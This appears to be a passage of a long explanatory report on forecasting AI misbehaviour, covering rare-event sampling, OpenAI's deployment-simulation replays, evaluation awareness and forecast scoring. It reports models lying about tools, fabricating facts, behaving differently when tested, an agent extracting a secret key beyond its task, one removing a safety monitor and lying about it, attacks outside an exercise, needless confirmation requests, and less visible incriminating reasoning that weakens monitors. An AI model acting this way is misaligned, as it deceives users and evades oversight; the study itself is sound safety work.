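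Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but it cannot work when searching for inputs that produce the rare output is impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but that code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, later found importance sampling less dependable, because it often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and so returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had scored estimates with the penalty r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite penalties,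 they adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu's replacement penalty is finite for an estimate of zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a new estimator based on *multilevel splitting*, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If a sample has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of six levels, given that it passed the one before, the final event has a probability of one in a million. At each level, the procedure discards the samples that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. They did this with activations, so some of their samples may not correspond to any real input. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, their estimator beat activation extrapolation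 on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate, so someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

### From single tokens to whole answers

A single token is rarely dangerous, so researchers have more recently estimated the probability that a model's complete answer to a fixed prompt will have some property. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, sets out a framework with three stages: defining the event as an extreme value of some score, estimating its probability, and then studying examples of it.

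They tested this on an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, estimating how often it produces text that is very hard to read. The procedure cuts a story at some point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours higher scores on a readability formula. The researchers ran it with several strengths of this bias and combined the results to recover the original probabilities. They could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could with about the same number of generated tokens. They warn that the estimates furthest into the tail might still change substantially with longer runs, though probably not by an order of magnitude.

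Many of the least readable stories repeated one syllable dozens of times. Once the repetition had started, the model assigned it a fairly high probability. A developer could therefore catch many of these failures early by checking for repetition, which takes little compute.

The approach depends on a score that rises gradually as an answer gets closer to the event. Readability has such a score, but "the agent deleted the customer's data" is either true or false. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a smooth substitute score. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), who were promoting a rival method, report in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the procedure found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000 in their comparison.

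That method uses importance sampling with a modified copy of the model as the altered distribution. The researchers adjust the copy's weights until it produces the rare event much more often, but they keep it close to the original because a large difference makes the correction unreliable. On a set of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation needed to adjust the weights. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, an estimate based on 128 samples was typically within a factor of 16 of the truth in 95% of repeated runs.

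The larger of Yang's two models had only 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers chose events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as whether certain tokens appear. They needed both restrictions to check the method. A developer applying it to a frontier model's most dangerous behaviour would have no true probability to compare the estimate with, and would need a training signal that leads towards the behaviour.

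Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model and periodically shift effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. This avoids training a second model. They report that the method is more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks, for both small models and large modern ones.

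Importance sampling can measure the tiny probability of failure on one prompt, and extreme-value methods such as Jones's can extrapolate from a few hundred prompts to millions. Both Jones and Dorman suggest combining the two, but the combined estimate would contain errors from both. For example, a measurement that misses half the ways a prompt can go wrong would place that prompt too low in the ranking used to fit the extrapolation line.

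### When users adapt

The rule of three, the extreme-value forecast and the sampling methods all require future inputs to come from the distribution the researchers sampled or specified. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and test only attackers who do not learn from the model's replies.

Real attackers learn from queries that work. Suppose one query in a million reliably defeats a model's safeguards. If a billion queries arrive at random, about 1,000 will succeed. But if someone finds a successful query and posts it online, and 1% of the next billion queries are copies of it, ten million will succeed. The original estimate may have been accurate for the users it described. When users adapt, however, a developer needs to know how hard it is to find a query that works, rather than how often one turns up by chance.

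Jones's forecast of the worst query estimates how well the best of n blind attempts would do. An attacker who learns from each failure should do at least as well with the same number of attempts, so the forecast is better read as a minimum for that attacker's success than as a maximum.

Developers can also search for failures by trying to break the model themselves or by using an algorithm to optimise the prompts. Finding a failure proves that it exists but doesn't show how often it will occur, and developers who find none may have searched in the wrong place. For a model that behaves well only on inputs it identifies as tests, Wu and Hilton discuss sampling from a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability, then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic. Each failure becomes rarer as the distribution widens, so this method needs estimators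 that work at even smaller probabilities.

Ordinary users also try a more capable model on jobs that nobody gave its predecessor, so last year's queries are an imperfect sample of next year's. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release, by tracking the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic and updating the forecast as they rise. This would correct for gradual changes in use, but a new kind of attack would show up only after somebody had tried it on the released model.

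## Replaying old conversations with an unreleased model

Jones and colleagues proposed measuring risk in live traffic after a release. OpenAI uses real conversations with its current model to forecast, before a release, how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this *deployment simulation* in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI removes the last answer from each conversation, has the unreleased model write a new one, and uses the share of bad new answers as the forecast. Most safety tests cannot provide this forecast because developers fill them with prompts chosen to make models fail. A model that fails on 20% of those prompts might fail on one ordinary prompt in a thousand or one in a million.

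### How the replay works

The procedure has six steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
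4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze a *grader* for each kind on it. A grader is a language model with fixed instructions for labelling answers.
5. Run the graders. The share of answers they flag is the forecast.
6. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

If a grader flags 30 of 200,000 replayed answers for harassment, the forecast for the live model is 15 per 100,000. This requires no curve fitting, because the same measurement applies to both replayed and live answers. The forecast assumes that people will bring the same kinds of conversation to the new model and that the replay reproduces the live product.

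The replay stops after one answer, although in real use a different answer might change what the user says next. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying information. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models, so the forecasts cover only part of what the models do.

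### The GPT-5.4 study

The main test was of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts in a public archive on 6 March, which they say was before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, weeks after the release. They did not inspect the outcomes until the next day, so the April forecasts were blind, though too late to inform the release. The archive confirms the date of the forecasts, and OpenAI offered no such record for its GPT-4 forecast, but outsiders still have to trust the team about what it had seen.

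These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

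The simulation almost exactly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

OpenAI's usual safety test, which the paper calls Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The team compared this test with the simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content over three successive releases. The actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

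Only four of those 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the other nine are backtests on earlier releases. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any of the chosen prompts, so the test could not indicate a direction. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the older test 9 times.

The older test can underestimate a new model's failure rate because it uses prompts on which earlier models failed, and a developer can fix those particular failures without fixing the rest. The simulation avoids this weakness. GPT-5.4, for example, failed on none of the test's prompts about non-violent crime. The team converted this score into a rate, using a line fitted to three earlier models, and got 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation's forecast was 12.0.

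### Against a forecast of no change

The simulation did much less well against a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same. Its forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, when scored by how improbable they made the observed counts. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

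The April forecasts had looked better, with a p-value of 0.20. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made predicting "no change" look worse than it was. A second correction strengthened the older test. The simulation still beat that test, with a p-value of 0.047, but they say nobody should treat this as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the results.

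Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 together, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight line. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, and the common ones tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the paper's rates imply a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of "no change". Both methods typically missed by a factor of about 1.5.

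The paper defends the simulation by noting that it beat the "no change" forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers care most about these categories, but selecting them guarantees that "no change" does badly, and nobody knows beforehand which they will be. A developer can only select categories by their forecasts. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them and in the opposite direction in three.

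A developer can do somewhat better by comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate instead of its actual rate, because any bias that affects both simulations equally cancels. The team did this for its direction forecasts, and OpenAI later adopted it for its published ones.

### Separating a faulty replay from changed usage

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. It was too low by a factor of 21 and got the direction of change wrong.

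A forecast can miss because the replay differs from the live product or because people use the new model differently. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after the release by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let R be the model's actual rate, S_new its rate when it replays its own conversations, and S_old its rate when it replays its predecessor's. Then

S_old / R = (S_new / R) × (S_old / S_new)

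The left side is the total error. The first factor on the right is the *environment error*, since the conversations come from the same period of use and only the surroundings differ. The second is the error from changed usage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 40, S_new is 20 and S_old is 30. The replay halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by half, so the two errors partly cancel and the forecast is only 25% too low.

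For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking forecast's error. The team suspects the main cause was using different software from the live product's to generate the replayed answers, and says it has since fixed this.

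This is fairly good news for the method, because engineers can improve a replay and can measure its faults before a release by replaying the current model's conversations with the current model. They cannot measure changes in how people use the model until people have the new one. Those changes mattered little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, two similar models in the same product, but they could matter far more for a model that can do something new.

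In many categories, rates varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the product. The team sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones would have worked better.

Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the search for new kinds of misbehaviour works. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught it before that release. For GPT-5.4 they audited about 700,000 real conversations, found nothing new, and concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred more than about once in 35,000 answers. A behaviour at that rate should turn up about 20 times in such a sample, but the conclusion assumes that the audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times. Catching one fairly common behaviour is limited support for that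 assumption.

### Whether the model can tell

Real conversations also do not look like tests, so they give a model less reason to change its behaviour.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave whole conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks that it was undergoing an alignment test and, separately, for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how others will grade or monitor it.

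| | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a particular file. Its false alarms in real use came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

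The replayed conversations evidently lack the clues that let a model recognise conventional tests, but this does not show that the model behaves the same in both settings. A model can recognise a test and still behave normally, or change its behaviour without writing down why. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations here, whereas an unreleased model continues conversations in which another model wrote the previous answers, and it might notice the difference in style.

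*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) provides more direct evidence about behaviour. It compares six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect on the success rate, in opposite directions for true and false descriptions.

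The model's guess about a test's purpose therefore seems to matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested, and OpenAI's detector does not measure that guess. The result also means conventional tests can overstate a danger. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

### Replaying agents without real tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its answer depends on what its tools return. It may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and by the time of the replay the files and websites have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk causing the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

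Williams and colleagues had a second language model make up the tools' responses. They gave it four aids:

- a record of the original task, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including any failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands safely
- a database of past commands and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

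They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about what guessing would produce.

The agent inside the simulation might still notice something, even though the judge failed to. The record of the original task also helps least when the new model approaches the task in a new way, which is when a new kind of misbehaviour is most likely. Still, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates of misalignment roughly matched those in real use.

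### From the GPT-5.5 forecasts to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was already publishing forecasts of this kind before the paper came out, in its *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), it forecast that about 56 in 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy, before any filtering outside the model. It called the method experimental and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases. For coding agents, it expected slightly more misalignment from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor.

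Nobody has properly checked those forecasts. By the time OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* in July 2026, it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with GPT-5.5's actual rates. The July forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, down from 56 in the earlier forecast for GPT-5.5. The simulations showed no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of that drop must come from changes in the measurement.

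OpenAI also improved the July forecasts by comparing one simulation with another and by publishing the environment error, measured on GPT-5.5. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, though several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained by chance. The company forecast 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful answers on mental health. It counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It did not adjust for testing many categories, so one or two of the reported changes may be due to chance.

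The closest thing to a later check on the forecasts involves OpenAI's own coding agents. The simulation indicated that Sol would take serious misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI reports increases "of similar magnitude" in its real internal traffic. This supports the forecast, but without the real rates a reader cannot judge how close it was.

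In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecast an improvement over Sol. The company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Sol and Astra. Its monitor flagged 73 serious actions by Sol and 34 by Astra, a fall of 53%. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages.

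A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but Astra might have behaved well because it suspected a test. Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning on 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated suspicion therefore does not explain the improvement, but Astra could still have behaved better because it suspected a test without saying so.

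OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) offers the simulation as evidence that Astra is better aligned, but it also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought. The monitor reads that chain of thought, so some of the fall in flags may reflect less visible evidence rather than better behaviour. This is a smaller worry for highly destructive acts, which usually show in the commands themselves, than for deception or deliberately poor work. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 53%.

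Astra's 34 flags amount to about one per 1,600 tasks, a rate that would produce about 63 serious cases in 100,000 tasks. OpenAI's disclosure in October that an agent had removed a safety monitor and lied about it is therefore not evidence against the forecast.

### What old conversations cannot reveal

Replay works only for fairly common behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. For anything rarer, a developer also needs tail extrapolation or a deliberate search for failures.

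An average over ordinary use can also hide a high rate in unusual circumstances. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the rate outside simulation could be lower. But few ordinary coding tasks resemble these challenges, so replaying those tasks would provide little evidence of how a model would behave in such circumstances.

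New abilities are harder to forecast this way. If the current model cannot manage a week-long project, its conversations will contain few requests for one, and replaying them will not show how the next model would handle it. The same applies to new products. When OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser, at the end of September 2026, it had no earlier public use of them to replay. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after such a change.

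Grader error is easy to overlook because the same graders are used for both the forecast and the later measurement. Suppose that 10 answers in 100,000 are harmful, and that the grader catches them all but also flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 60 answers per 100,000, of which about 50 are false alarms. The forecast and the later measurement could agree at 60 despite this error. If the new model doubled the true rate to 20, the reported rate would rise only to about 70.

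Graders may also fail to recognise new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI tested its coding monitor on 21 real transcripts that people had judged serious, and it rated them serious 97.6% of the time. The company then removed each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions in turn, to imitate an unfamiliar kind. The monitor still detected nearly all the serious cases, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious. Since OpenAI's reviewers mostly read the cases rated serious, they could miss many of the serious cases that the monitor rated lower.

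### Checks by outsiders

OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the graders, ran the replays and judged the results, using conversations that nobody else can see. Outsiders could not have found the wrong figure for fabricated facts, because the correct figure was in the company's private data. The team found and disclosed the error itself, though the error had made its method look better.

Outsiders can run a rougher version on public conversations. WildChat is a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, when researchers gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The forecasts were off from the real ChatGPT rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were right about which of two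 models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An outside auditor usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. When the graders could not see it, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be chance. With an error of that size, an auditor could still tell a common failing from a rare one, but could not detect that a rate had doubled. WildChat also consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, and nobody yet knows how well it would forecast the behaviour of another company's models.

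## Scoring forecasts and the record of expert judgement

OpenAI's replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 looked excellent when judged by correlation, but did no better than a forecast of no change by another measure. A forecaster who chooses the measure after seeing the outcomes can usually find a flattering one, so it is best to choose it when making the forecast.

### Scoring a probability

The two usual scores for a yes-or-no event are

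Brier score = (p − o)²

log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

where p is the stated probability of the event, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better for both.

Suppose Anna and Ben forecast whether a new model will pass each of ten tests. Anna says 80% every time and Ben says 99%. A baseline forecast uses the previous model's pass rate, 70%. The new model passes nine of the tests.

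| | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna (80%) | 0.100 | 0.362 |
| Ben (99%) | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| Baseline (70%) | 0.130 | 0.441 |

Ben narrowly beats Anna on the Brier score, but on the log score he does worse than even the baseline. The difference comes from the one test the model failed. The Brier score for a single forecast can't exceed 1, while the log score has no upper limit. If Ben had given a 100% chance that the model would pass that test, his log score would have been infinite.

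The log score is better than the Brier score for forecasts of disasters because it distinguishes more sharply between very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an accident at one in a thousand, another puts it at one in a million, and the accident happens. Their Brier scores are both almost 1, but their log scores are 6.9 and 13.8.

Both scores reward honest forecasts. If Anna believes the chance of a pass is 90%, she can expect her best score by saying 90%. Statisticians call scores with this property *proper*. On these ten tests, a forecast of 90% would have beaten both hers and Ben's.

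Dividing a forecaster's Brier score by a baseline's and subtracting the result from 1 gives the forecaster's improvement over the baseline. Anna's score of 0.100 is 23% better than the baseline's. Her score alone would not show whether she forecast well, because a low score is easy to get when the events are nearly certain.

### Scoring a range

For a quantity such as a benchmark score, forecasters often give a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the result. *Coverage* is the share of ranges that do contain it. A forecaster could reach 90% coverage by making nine ranges very wide and the tenth very narrow, so a better measure for a 90% range adds its width to 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better. If the result is 75, a range of 60 to 80 scores 20 and a range of 40 to 95 scores 55. If the result is 85, the narrow range scores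 120 and the wide one still scores 55.

Judging coverage, the share of a forecaster's ranges that contain the result, takes many outcomes. If a forecaster's 90% ranges are calibrated, two or more out of ten will miss about 26% of the time, so two misses are no reason for alarm. Four or more will miss only about 1% of the time. But a forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the result only 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of getting nine or ten hits out of ten. After a hundred forecasts, the two forecasters would be easy to tell apart, with about 90 hits against about 70. METR's upper bound on OpenAI's time horizons was a single forecast, which is too few to judge coverage.

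The outcomes also have to be independent, which they rarely are in AI. One unexpectedly good model can set records on ten benchmarks in the same week, and a forecaster who missed all ten has in effect made one mistake.

### Overconfidence in physics

Physicists publish an uncertainty with every measurement of a constant of nature, and later measurements show whether it was large enough. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined the history of several constants and found that the stated uncertainties had consistently been too small. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The true figure is about 299,792, so his error was four times his stated uncertainty.

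Birge was summarising several experiments that agreed with one another. One explanation Henrion and Fischhoff consider is that physicists look hard for mistakes when a result differs from the accepted value and stop looking when it matches. The experiments then agree more closely than they should, and anyone who judges the uncertainty from their agreement will underestimate it. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by debugging a disappointing test result but accepting one that falls on the trend line.

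Psychologists have found even worse overconfidence in people answering general questions. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time, and the ranges missed it more than 40% of the time. Training roughly halved the figure. Physicists do much better, probably because they can calculate part of the uncertainty from their instruments. They have to guess the rest, which comes from unnoticed faults in the experiment, and they tend to underestimate that part.

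### Fifty predictions for one footing

Engineers have tested their judgement in prediction contests, in which everyone forecasts the result of the same experiment before it is public. *Blind Prediction Contest* (Machacek, Liaudat and Zachert, 2025) describes one for a model pile pushed sideways in sand. Teams could use any method but had to say which, so that the organisers could compare methods as well as people.

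*Insights from a shallow foundation load-settlement prediction exercise* (Doherty, Gourvenec and Gaone, 2017) reports the results of an earlier contest at Ballina, where other researchers had built the test embankment on soft clay. The organisers cast two nearly identical concrete footings, each 1.8 metres square, and piled blocks on them until the ground gave way. Beforehand, 88 engineers from 13 countries, who could consult a large online collection of measurements of the clay, had submitted 50 sets of forecasts. These were Class A predictions in Lambe's terms.

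The footings failed at a load of 205 kilonewtons, about the weight of 21 tonnes. Forecasts of that load ranged from 130 to 2,240 kilonewtons. Only about 10% were within 20% of the measured load, and 45% were within 50%. At a quarter of that load, a footing sank 3 millimetres, while forecasts ranged from 0.1 to 877 millimetres.

Combining the entries didn't help much. The median forecast of the failure load was 61% too high, because 82% of the entrants had overestimated it, which is the more dangerous error. Engineers guard against such errors by dividing the calculated strength by a safety factor, often about 3 for a footing like this. Even with that factor, three of the 50 entries would have led to a design load above what the ground could carry.

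When Doherty and colleagues put six different measurements of the clay's strength into a simple standard model, the answers were between 26% too low and 33% too high, and half were within about 5%. They already knew the result, so this doesn't show that they would have won, but it does suggest that most of the spread in the predictions came from how entrants chose their inputs and set up their calculations, rather than from the data. Some entrants, for example, overlooked a 30-centimetre gap between the footing and the wall of the pit.

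The contest asked for single numbers rather than ranges, so it measured accuracy but not calibration. An engineer who forecast 330 but thought 200 was quite possible got the same score as one who was certain of 330.

### Weighting the experts

*Structured expert elicitation* is meant to get better judgements from the same people. The organisers define the target quantity precisely and give everyone the same evidence. Each expert then privately writes down a low, middle and high estimate, so that a confident or senior colleague can't set the group's answer. In many versions the experts then see one another's reasons and revise their estimates.

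The simplest way to combine experts' answers is to give every expert equal weight. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed that organisers also ask the experts test questions from the same field, to which only the organisers know the answers, and weight each expert by how well they answer.

In the usual version, an expert gives three numbers for each question. The truth should fall below the lowest 5% of the time, between the lowest and the middle one 45% of the time, between the middle and the highest 45% of the time, and above the highest 5% of the time. Cooke's accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. It comes from the statistic

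2N · Σ s · ln(s/p)

where N is the number of test questions, p is the intended share for each of the four bins (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), and s is the share of true answers that fell into it.

Suppose that on 20 test questions the true answers fall into one expert's four bins 2, 8, 8 and 2 times. The four answers in the outer bins are misses, where two would have been ideal, and the expert scores about 0.62. A second expert has five answers in each bin, so half of the ranges missed, and scores about 0.00014. Cooke multiplies this accuracy score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, but narrowness varies much less between experts, so the first would get thousands of times the weight of the second. In practice, one or two experts often get nearly all the weight.

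The argument for weighting experts by their scores on test questions is that experts differ enormously in calibration, and reputation is a poor guide to who is good. But a score based on ten or twenty questions is noisy, so the best scorer may just have been lucky. In 2008, Robert Clemen tested Cooke's weights on 14 studies by leaving out one test question at a time, computing the weights from the rest, and scoring the combined forecast on the missing question. Cooke's weights didn't consistently beat equal ones.

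Cooke objected that this check is unfair to his method. Leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it, and the check then scores them on that question. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tried many ways of splitting the questions across 33 newer studies, and performance weights did better in most of the studies. Cooke has an interest in the result, but his objection to the earlier check is a good one. Performance weighting probably helps somewhat, as long as the test questions resemble the real one.

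That condition is hard to meet for an AI model unlike any before it. An organiser could test people on unpublished scores of recent models, but skill at that may not carry over to judging, say, whether a model will resist being shut down. The best evidence on this comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered short- and long-term questions about threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, accuracy on the first 38 questions to be settled was almost uncorrelated with people's views on the long-term risks. The accurate forecasters disagreed about those risks as much as everyone else, so giving them more weight would not have resolved the disagreement.

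### The record on AI

Experts in the same tournament underestimated AI progress. Participants gave probabilities for how high language models would score on three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), and for when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
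| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did much better here by the log score, averaging about 1.6 against 2.6 (lower is better), but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues", partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median forecast was far more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat "no change", but it did not beat the trend rule.

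Forecasts for 2025 came out better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They forecast the best scores that any model would reach by the end of the year:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
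|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was closer than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks, though only slightly on SWE-bench Verified. Its near-perfect accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from people who answered before then was about 30% below the final result, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it.

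About four in five of the 80% ranges for benchmark scores contained the result, as well-calibrated ranges should. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than the number of ranges suggests, because the hundreds of ranges covered only five results.

The same people did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the actual figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The answer was about 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been closer. They put the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its models at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.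 OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for those forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than saying 50% each time.

These risk levels are awkward to forecast because they depend on a company's decision as well as on its model. Some respondents thought OpenAI would be reluctant to announce a dangerous ability, but in biology it raised the level partly as a precaution, before it had firm proof of the danger.

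### The median expert and LiveCodeBench Pro

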